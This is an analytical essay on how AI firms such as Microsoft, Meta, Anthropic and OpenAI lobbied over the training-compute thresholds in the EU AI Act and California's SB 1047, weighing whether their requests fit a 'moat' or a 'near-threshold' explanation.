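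It is harder to say whether OpenAI contradicted itself. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought so, and told Perrigo that the company says "Please regulate us" to politicians but refuses when they propose to turn its own safety practices into a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented on an early draft at officials' request, and that both the technology and the draft had changed since. OpenAI could consistently oppose heavy duties for GPT-3 in 2022 and later support licences for something far more powerful. Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* gave European readers the same blueprint the company had presented to Americans.

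The less charitable reading is that companies most like regulation when it is a long way off. Altman's remarks in London in May 2023, the same month as his Senate testimony, lend this some support. He told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. The licences he had proposed in Washington would have been much more burdensome than the duties the European Parliament was considering, but they would have applied to models that did not yet exist.

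### The fight over foundation models

The final negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission ran from June to December 2023. *Byte by byte* reports that in early September Google wrote to member states asking them to narrow the Act to "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, but asked for the removal of references to independent experts and an exemption for models that a company had not put on the market.

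In October the negotiators considered a separate top tier for "very capable" models, with outside vetting and independent audits. Microsoft and Google took different sides. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked the EU to focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". A few days later Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier. It compared the tier to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the finished car. The Future Society, a policy group, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

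Corporate Europe Observatory sees Microsoft's paper as a clever way to free weaker models from the law. That may be right, and Microsoft would have benefited if it sold weaker models of its own. But most of the companies that specialised in weaker models were Microsoft's smaller competitors, and Microsoft would not have asked to exempt them if it were trying to burden them. Google's request fits the near-threshold claim better, because Google was objecting to a category it expected to be in.

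The strongest opposition came from two European start-ups. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in spring 2023, had 22 employees and very good political connections. Its adviser and lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation of AI in 2022 as French digital minister, but later wrote that the planned rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, argued that the law should regulate only applications, not models, which was close to what Google and Microsoft had been saying for more than a year. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023.

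France and Germany backed their start-ups, arguing that the Act should not regulate general-purpose AI at all because doing so would put French and German providers at a competitive disadvantage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Italy joined them, and at one meeting in the autumn Parliament's negotiators walked out. The start-ups' lobbying may also have served American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the talks saw Microsoft and Google lobby less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front.

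### How 10^25 entered the Act

The December 2023 compromise kept two tiers. All general-purpose models had fairly light transparency duties, and those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were automatically placed in the systemic-risk category. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the figure on 7 December, citing the news site Euractiv. It is less clear why the negotiators chose 10^25. According to a secondhand news report, Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that the aim was to capture the leading models of the day, but also claimed that lawmakers had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would qualify. None of the company positions described above gives a figure in FLOP.

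Very few models were above the threshold. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar writing on 9 December, named GPT-4, "potentially Gemini", and perhaps one or two others. He complained that the threshold was too high. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so both counts relied on outside estimates.

By the formula from the first section, most other models were far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of the threshold. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10^23, or about 8%. Mistral's first public model had roughly 7 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 120 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

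Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine". This is roughly what the near-threshold claim predicts, since both companies objected less once the heaviest duties no longer applied to their models. But Mistral's models in 2023 were more than a factor of ten below 10^25, so the claim explains its position only if the company was thinking of its future models, which a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI presumably was. Mensch may also have been satisfied because the compromise largely exempted open-source models, and Mistral had released its first model openly. He still opposed any duty to disclose what he considered business secrets.

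### Where 10^26 came from

The American figure is slightly older. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. These were interim figures, to be used until the Commerce Department defined its own. The order did not explain either number.

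The order's scope resembled that of the voluntary safety commitments several leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and the order's threshold also excluded every existing model. The order's reporting requirement was similar to Microsoft's proposal that developers notify a regulator before large training runs, but much less demanding. Companies got a formal chance to comment on the threshold in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule.

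This resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom, and it lends little support to the moat claim. The reporting duty covered no existing model, so it could not have burdened an entrant in 2023. The gap between the two figures matters more for the near-threshold claim. GPT-4 was above the EU threshold and below the American one, so OpenAI had a reason to want the EU threshold raised but little reason to care about the American one until its next generation of models.

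## What have firms asked the EU to change about its 10^25 threshold?

After the AI Act became law, a company unhappy with the Act's coverage could ask the European Commission to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act. It could also try to influence the Commission's guidelines, which tell developers how to count training compute and which companies must comply. The best time to do both was spring 2025, because the duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August.

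### The draft of April 2025

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, released draft guidelines in April 2025 and took comments until 22 May. The draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, dealt with questions that the Act leaves open. It could not change the 10^25 threshold, because that figure is in the Act.

One question was which models count as general-purpose. The Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data", but does not define "large". The AI Office proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. It based this number on four unnamed models with one to four billion parameters, trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing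 that its model only transcribes speech. Developers above this lower threshold must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but passing it does not trigger the systemic-risk duties.

The draft also covered companies that modify someone else's model. A company would have taken on the ordinary duties for its modification once it used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP. For the largest Llama 2 model, that corresponds to further training on only about 8 billion tokens, compared with the 2 trillion Meta used originally.

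A company that modified a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP took on systemic-risk duties if it used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^24, for the modification. If the base model was below 10^25 FLOP, the company took on the duties when the base model's compute plus its own exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided it could reasonably be expected to know the base model's compute.

Adding the two figures could produce odd results. Suppose a start-up spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP fine-tuning a model that took 9.9 × 10^24 to train. The total is 1.01 × 10^25, so the start-up would have to assess the systemic risks of the whole model. If it spent the same amount fine-tuning a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 to train, it would have no systemic-risk duties. The AI Office reasoned that the larger model's developer would already have assessed it, whereas nobody would have assessed the smaller one.

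The draft would also have required developers to count the compute they used for synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. It presumed that an approximation was valid if it changed the final figure by less than 5%.

### Microsoft's request for 10^26

The clearest request to raise the threshold is in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper filed in Germany's lobby register as SG2506230035. The paper doesn't name its author, but according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the EU consultation closed. Part of it is written as an answer to a consultation question, so Microsoft probably made the same points to the Commission.

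Microsoft wanted the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, "ideally" before 2 August. It argued that the 10^25 threshold risked covering "a broader range of less capable models than the regulation originally intended". The deadline was unrealistic because Microsoft's paper reached Berlin less than six weeks beforehand, and Article 97 of the Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act of this kind. The Commission could have met the deadline only if both institutions had agreed early not to object.

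The argument about the law's original purpose is stronger. When negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, observers thought it covered GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models. By July 2025, more than 30 models were above it, according to the newsletter AiNews. Whether that made the threshold too low depends on whether lawmakers meant to cover only the few leading models or any model about as powerful as GPT-4. Microsoft itself warned that a compute threshold can miss large performance gains that developers achieve with relatively little compute, which supports a lower number or a different kind of test.

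Microsoft proposed a capability test as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold. It called direct evaluation of a model's capabilities the best measure, but accepted compute for now because benchmarks go out of date quickly and nobody had standardised them. In 2023 it had likewise wanted to start with compute and move to capability later. If developers could choose which test applied, however, a model would be covered only if it both exceeded the compute threshold and scored highly on capability. A strong model trained with compute below the threshold would still not be covered.

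Microsoft also wanted to loosen a capability rule in the draft Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply with the Act. The draft let a company skip a new safety process for a model derived from one that had already been through the process, as long as the new model scored no higher on the leading general benchmarks. Microsoft wanted to require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. A derived model could then meet the benchmark condition even if it was better than the original at autonomy and software engineering, the two categories most relevant to a model that acts by itself. It might still fail the Code's other conditions, including one against modifications meant to increase general capabilities.

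### Synthetic data and modified models

Microsoft's request to leave out compute used for synthetic data could decide whether a fairly small model counts as a systemic-risk model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps only the best trillion, the generation takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the trillion it kept, takes another 2.7 × 10^24. The total is just above 10^25, and three-quarters of it comes from generating text.

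Microsoft objected that the amount of compute spent on synthetic data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training run, and that developers could not technically isolate the compute used to generate the data they kept. The objection has some merit, since a developer with a wasteful filter would report more compute than one with an efficient filter for the same finished model. But the draft allowed reasonable estimates where a developer could not get exact information. The bigger obstacle was legal, because Recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, expressly lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities to count. Microsoft was asking the Commission to use non-binding guidelines to exclude an activity that lawmakers had listed.

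Microsoft had a stronger objection to adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the base model. It pointed out that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model by making a minor change to a model just under the 10^25 threshold. The rule might discourage safety improvements, because a company could avoid the duties by not modifying the model. Companies that modify a model might also not know how much compute the original developer had used, since the draft Code required developers to disclose it only to authorities.

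This request is the opposite of what the moat claim predicts for modified models, but Microsoft had commercial reasons to make it. Customers use and adapt models through its platform, so a rule that deterred them would have cost it business. In the same paper, Microsoft asked the Commission to confirm that the original developer, not the platform, is responsible for a model's compliance unless the two agree otherwise by contract.

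One of Microsoft's requests would have hurt its competitor Meta. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, and Microsoft wanted the Commission to state that licences such as MIT and Apache qualify but Llama 4's more restrictive licence does not. However, Meta is an established company, not a new entrant, and the exemption never applies to systemic-risk models. For any Llama model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have gained far more from the higher threshold than it lost from the stricter reading of open source.

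### What the Commission changed

The Commission published the final guidelines in July 2025. Several changes helped developers, but the Commission refused Microsoft's request on synthetic data and did not raise the 10^25 threshold.

| Setting | April 2025 draft | Microsoft's request | Final position, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^22 FLOP | Keep compute as the measure for now | More than 10^23 FLOP |
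| Systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 FLOP, fixed in the Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute for synthetic data | Counts | Should not count | Counts, even for discarded data |
| Modifying another company's model | Fixed amounts, or base and modification together above 10^25 | Do not add the two together | More than a third of the original model's training compute |
| Accuracy of estimates | Approximations valid within 5% | Flexibility until standards exist | Within 30% |

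The rise from 10^22 to 10^23 probably helped developers of small models most. Of the four models that the AI Office used to set the draft threshold, three were above 10^22 but only one was above 10^23. Microsoft had not asked for this threshold to be raised, and AFME, a trade body for financial firms in Europe, had accepted 10^22. Financial firms mostly use models that other companies develop, and the ordinary duties include giving information to companies that build on a model. A low threshold could therefore help AFME's members, because more of their suppliers would have to document their products.

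The new rule for modified models was even more generous. Under the draft, a company could have taken on duties by training Llama 2 on another 8 billion tokens. Under the final rule, it would have to use about 670 billion, a third of the original 2 trillion. For the hypothetical model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification compute that triggers systemic-risk duties rose from about 3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The start-up in the earlier example, which used 2% of the original model's compute, would no longer have any duties as a model provider.

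This change addressed most of Microsoft's complaint, although we can't tell from its paper whether Microsoft caused it, since other companies could have raised the same problem. The Commission also gave up little at the time, because the AI Office had said in its draft that few modifications, if any, were large enough to reach even the systemic-risk amount it was proposing.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* also reports the 30% margin. The margin makes compliance easier for everyone but exempts only models close to a threshold.

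### Meta's wider objection

In May and June 2025, Meta lobbied for a pause of the whole Act. Its German subsidiary sent a two-page paper, filed as SG2506240067, to the digital ministry on 19 May, members of the German parliament on 23 May and the economy ministry on 13 June (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften*, 2026). In the paper's title, Meta urged Europe to "Stop the Clock" and rethink the Act, and it argued that carrying on would hold back growth and AI development.

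In July Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, as saying the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In September the company wrote to the German economy ministry again. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026) says the company wanted to revise the Code, the new guidelines and the transparency templates.

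Meta made its fullest case against the threshold on 14 October 2025, in response to the Commission's call for evidence on its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the Act and remove the rules for general-purpose models altogether, so that the law would regulate uses of AI instead. Google and Microsoft had argued for the same approach in 2022. Meta also wrote that guidance and delegated acts could not fix the regime's structural problems, so Microsoft's preferred remedy, a delegated act raising the threshold, would not have satisfied Meta.

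Meta's main argument was that training compute is a poor indicator of risk. It cited DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and Stanford's S1, which could reason about as well as models that cost far more to train. This is a good reason to doubt that the 10^25 threshold covers every dangerous model, but it doesn't show that the models above it are safe. Someone worried about dangerous models below the threshold could ask the Commission to designate efficient models individually, which the Act already allows.

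Meta's argument about measurement is weaker. Meta said that estimates of training compute can differ widely, that logging could cost millions of euros for a single leading model, and that even the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin. But the guidelines also accept a short formula based on parameters and tokens, which needs no hardware logging. AiNews gives an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for one Llama 4 model, and even 30% less would be 3.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

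On that estimate, Meta had a model between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted it. If the near-threshold claim were right, Meta would have wanted that increase. Its request instead fits a company that would prefer to have no rules on models at all. The request fits the moat claim even less well. Meta is one of the largest companies in the field and could afford compliance more easily than almost any start-up, but it called the rules a significant barrier to entering the market and asked for their removal. Meta may have mentioned new entrants because they make a more sympathetic case than it does, but the removal would still have lowered their costs.

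### The other large developers

Google's lobbying in Germany focused on the burden of the duties. In February 2025 it sent members of parliament a one-page note, *AI Act Code of Practice*, warning that the draft Code threatened to upset the Act's balance between supporting innovation and requiring compliance. Google also wanted the EU's rules to fit with those of the OECD, the G7 and the White House (Lobbyregister, *Google Germany GmbH*, 2025). Amazon said it wanted the Act implemented uniformly under a central supervisor (Lobbyregister, *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act*, 2026). Neither company asked for a particular compute threshold in these statements.

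*Europe's New AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they would sign the Code. A company could sign without supporting the 10^25 threshold, since it can accept the duties for its best models and still want fewer of its other models to carry them. Signing also had practical benefits. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code, while companies that did not sign might face more requests for information. Microsoft's paper asked for both a higher threshold and extra time for companies that signed.

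### Why ask for 10^26?

In mid-2025, even a leading company could benefit from raising the threshold to 10^26, because few companies had models far above 10^25. Grok 3 had become the first model to cross 10^26 only that February, so most of the 30 or so models above the EU threshold must have been in the range that Microsoft wanted to exempt. The change would have removed most models from the systemic-risk category, including some, such as GPT-4, that had been the best in the world a year or two earlier.

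Many of those models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so their developers had until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Models released after that date had no such grace period, although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Microsoft's preferred date would therefore have mattered most to companies about to release a model.

Microsoft, one of these firms, announced in late August 2025 a language model called MAI-1-preview, which it had trained itself on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At half of their peak speed, that many chips perform 10^25 FLOP in about 16 days and 10^26 in a little over five months, so a training run of one to three months would have used an amount of compute between the two thresholds. This is only an inference from the number of chips, but if it is right, Microsoft has a direct reason to want a 10^26 threshold. Its work with OpenAI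 does not give it the same reason, because OpenAI, as the developer, is responsible for the duties that apply to its own models.

If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, a company whose best model is already above that level would see its obligations reduced only for its other models. The AI Office's draft required a developer to assess risks and put technical safeguards in place separately for each distinct systemic-risk model, but let it set up its governance once for all of them. Suppose a company sells one model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and four cheaper ones trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of separate assessments from five to one, but the company would still need the governance.

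The draft also gave a company whose model was well above both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP a less obvious reason to favor raising the threshold. When a developer modified its own model, the AI Office would presume that the result was a new systemic-risk model if the modification used more than a third of the Act's threshold. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would have raised that amount from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could then have added a further training stage of 3 × 10^25 FLOP to its 3 × 10^26 FLOP model without triggering the presumption.

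Companies might also have wanted 10^26 because American proposals used that figure, and a single threshold is easier to comply with than two. Microsoft's stated reason was instead to bring the threshold into line with "current technological practices", although it did want international standards for measuring compute.

All of these reasons fit the near-threshold claim or a wish for simpler rules better than they fit the moat claim. Microsoft asked for a threshold of 10^26 even though it would have exempted every start-up with a model in the same range as the incumbents' smaller models. The paper does not request a revenue test, but that is weak evidence of Microsoft's view of one, because the Commission could not have added such a test through guidelines or through a delegated act that changed only the compute number.

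Raising the threshold to 10^26 would no longer remove nearly every model from the systemic-risk category. If the leaders' training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 3, the largest models of December 2026 are above 10^27. The higher threshold would exempt the leaders' models trained with less compute, along with those of companies trying to catch up.

### The threshold since the guidelines

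Governments also pressed the EU to revisit the threshold. In 2025, Germany proposed revising the criteria for systemic-risk models. Microsoft had written to a German ministry that June, but this doesn't show that the company influenced the proposal. In its October submission, Meta listed Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia among the governments that wanted simpler AI rules, and noted that many European chief executives had called for a pause.

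The companies kept lobbying as the Digital Omnibus moved forward. According to Lobbyregister's updated entry on the KI Verordnung (2026), Microsoft sent the German digital ministry a new paper on the AI Act in October 2025 and two more in March 2026. The last of these also went to members of parliament. Meta sent the ministry papers in February and March 2026.

The official text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, almost a year after the date by which Microsoft had hoped it would be raised to 10^26. No delegated act raising the threshold had taken effect by then, though the consolidated text would not show one still in its three-month objection period. The rules that Meta wanted removed also remained in the Act.

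## What did firms say about the thresholds in California's SB 1047?

A year before Microsoft asked the EU for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, California lawmakers debated a bill that used the same number. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In 2023 companies had discussed thresholds mostly without numbers. With SB 1047, they could respond to a specific number in a bill that had a good chance of becoming law.

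### How the bill's scope changed

Wiener kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold while rewriting much of the rest of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists eight amended versions between March and early July alone. The 5 June version dropped the Senate's alternative test, which also covered models expected to perform similarly to one trained with 10^26 FLOP. It also added the $100 million cost condition, calculated at the average market price of cloud computing.

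The table compares that version with the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed two weeks later, and with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed.

| Setting | 5 June | Committee amendments, 18 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Same | Same |
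| Fine-tuned model counts as new | More than 25% of the original model's compute | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million |
| Who may change the compute numbers | Legislature | A new Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, from 2027, if a new board approves |
| Who may change the dollar amounts | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

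The original developer stayed responsible for a modified model unless the fine-tuning exceeded a threshold, in which case responsibility passed to the company that did the fine-tuning. This rule mattered most to companies that release models for anyone to download. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised to free these companies from liability once others had substantially fine-tuned their models.

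Committee staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide margin. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. They also cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the original training data.

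The final text also has a gap. Read literally, it holds the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for less would be neither a new covered model nor a "derivative" of the old one. That looks like a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning is the most common kind.

The committee wanted the agency to be able to raise or lower the main compute threshold. Its staff thought that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of mass harm, and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless. But because of the cost condition, lowering the threshold would have had little effect unless computing became more expensive. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, noted that 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million at the time, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $20 million. Even with a compute threshold of 10^25,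 the law would not have covered that model, because it would have failed the cost condition. The agency had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $30 million and the cost condition for fine-tuning was only $10 million.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. Anthropic wanted the Government Operations Agency to be able to *raise* the main threshold "to further narrow the scope of covered models", and did not propose a power to lower it. The power to raise it would have made little practical difference because of the cost condition. The proposal is still evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because an incumbent hoping to burden smaller rivals should prefer an agency that can lower the threshold to cover them.

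Its request on fine-tuning is harder to classify. Anthropic proposed replacing the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the greater of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost. If the original model cost $100 million, the new threshold would have been $10 million, about a third of what 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost. If it cost $1 billion, the threshold would have been $100 million, more than three times what 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost. So the proposal would at first have placed duties on more companies that build on other developers' models, as the moat claim predicts, but on fewer later, as original models became more expensive. Anthropic said that a threshold in dollars would be more predictable and that fine-tuning another developer's model on that scale was rare. A typical start-up also could not spend $10 million on one modification.

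Most of Anthropic's letter was about duties and enforcement. The company wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division, arguing that a new agency without experience of building such models might write bad standards. It also wanted to let companies decide what went into their safety protocols and to bar the state from suing over a protocol's content before any harm had occurred. In return, it accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had contributed to it, even if somebody else had misused the model.

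By 21 August lawmakers had made many of the changes. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It asked for no further change to the thresholds, which it said would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while largely exempting smaller developers. Its remaining concerns included the rules for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. A year later, when it endorsed the successor bill, Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued it.

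### The companies that opposed the bill

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day as Anthropic's second letter, but did not ask for a different threshold. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters for federal agencies, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the Attorney General's powers and the planned Board of Frontier Models, it objected to a state holding those powers.

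OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's 2023 call for licences and audits above a high threshold. The bill also set a high threshold and required audits, but it did not require a licence. OpenAI's two positions are consistent only if it cared more about which government made the rules than about how burdensome they were.

In June, Meta privacy executive Rob Sherman had sent Wiener a five-page letter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", meaning that nobody had yet agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. He also called the bill's demands on open-source developers unrealistic and warned that small firms would suffer. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*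 (2024), Meta argued that developers would release fewer models openly if they feared responsibility for everything others did with them. Meta had a stake in this because anyone could download and alter its Llama models. These objections concern duties and liability, and neither article reports that Meta asked to move the threshold.

There is less evidence about Google and Microsoft. The Markup reports no request about thresholds from either company, and says the bill's opponents concentrated on its testing requirements and other safety provisions. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft also sent a long letter.

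Trade associations were more specific. CCIA (2024), whose members include Google and Meta, compared the bill to holding the designers of powerful engines liable for any dangerous product others built with those engines. It also opposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers. NetChoice (2024), writing with several policy groups, was unusual in criticising the thresholds directly. It objected to the agency's power to redefine a "covered model" and complained that the bill left companies unsure which models were in scope.

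The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill regulated a technology rather than its high-risk uses, much as Google and Microsoft had argued in Brussels in 2022. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, written after the debate over the bill, says that "no amount of fixing or fine tuning" would have met its concerns. An organisation with that view would have opposed the bill at any threshold. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz (2024) and more than 130 start-up founders also opposed it.

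One trade group, Chamber of Progress (2024), used the moat argument against the bill. It objected in April that SB 1047 favoured existing models "at the expense of startups", because models built on an incumbent's model escaped most duties, while a newcomer's own large model did not. This objection was stronger in April, when performance alone could bring a cheaper model under the bill, than after June, when the bill covered a newcomer's model only if it cost more than $100 million to train.

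### What lawmakers granted

The main thresholds had reached their final form by 18 June, before Anthropic or OpenAI sent the letters described above. After that, lawmakers mostly changed the duties, and many of those changes followed Anthropic's July letter.

| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Final text |
|---|---|
| An agency that can raise the main threshold | An agency that can raise or lower the compute number |
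| Fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10% of the original cost | 3 × 10^25 FLOP stays, with $10 million as an extra condition |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| No lawsuits over a protocol's content before harm | Narrowed, but the Attorney General can still seek court orders |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging a developer's care | Adopted |
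| Remove the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Removed |
| Remove mentions of perjury | Removed |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |

The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused these changes, because others had complained about some of the same provisions. But Anthropic clearly got more of what it wanted on duties than on thresholds. The extra $10 million condition changed nothing at 2024 prices, since 3 × 10^25 FLOP already cost about three times that. Lawmakers moved slightly away from Anthropic's position on the agency's power. The June text directed the agency to target models posing "the greatest risk" of critical harm, while the final text said "significant risk", which could include more models.

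Some duties also became stricter. The June amendments would have started mandatory audits in 2028, and the final text started them in 2026, although it no longer required an auditor's certificate before a model's release. The Chamber of Commerce had complained about an exemption for developers who could show before training that a model would lack dangerous capabilities, arguing that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed and abolished the exemption, so the duties would apply to every model above the threshold, which the Chamber probably didn't want.

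A company that objected mainly to one provision would be expected to soften its opposition once lawmakers fixed it, as Anthropic did. But CCIA repeated its engine comparison on 23 August, after the amendments, and again when it asked Newsom for a veto (CCIA, 2024).

### Musk and xAI

On 26 August Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted that California "should probably pass" the bill. He said it was a tough call and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, Fortune (2024) reported. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, also supported the bill, according to an earlier Fortune article (2024). An affiliate of his nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, had co-sponsored the bill.

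xAI was very near the line. In June, committee staff had estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the compute that SB 1047 required. xAI's Grok 3 crossed 10^26 FLOP six months after Musk's post. If Newsom had signed the bill, its duties would probably have applied to Grok 3's release.

According to the near-threshold claim, a company in this position will ask for a higher threshold, but Musk did not ask for one in his post. The moat claim doesn't explain his support well either. xAI was a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so it was closer to an entrant than an incumbent. Musk may have wanted to slow down those rivals, but his own company would have had the same duties. In 2023 he had signed a public letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, so his support for the bill fits a view he had already expressed.

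### Did the companies oppose liability or coverage?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all opposed SB 1047, although the moat claim might suggest that incumbents should have supported it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth campaign group and one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. If so, they did not object to the bill's coverage and might have accepted the same thresholds with different duties, and the moat claim would still partly hold.

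None of the five companies is known to have asked for a specific new compute threshold, and objections to the bill varied. CCIA complained mainly about liability for other people's misuse, while OpenAI based the argument in its letter on the need for federal rules. The Chamber of Commerce rejected any regulation of models themselves. Anthropic accepted liability for catastrophes but opposed the new agency.

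Liability also gives large developers little protection from start-ups, because the risk of a lawsuit grows with the number of people using a model, while the cost of an audit is fixed. SB 1047's civil penalties grew with the cost of training compute, too. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could bring a penalty of up to 10% of that cost, and later ones up to 30%. For a model with $100 million of training compute, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. A company seeking protection from start-ups should therefore have tried to remove the liability and keep the audits and paperwork. None of the five is known to have asked for that combination, and Anthropic proposed nearly the reverse.

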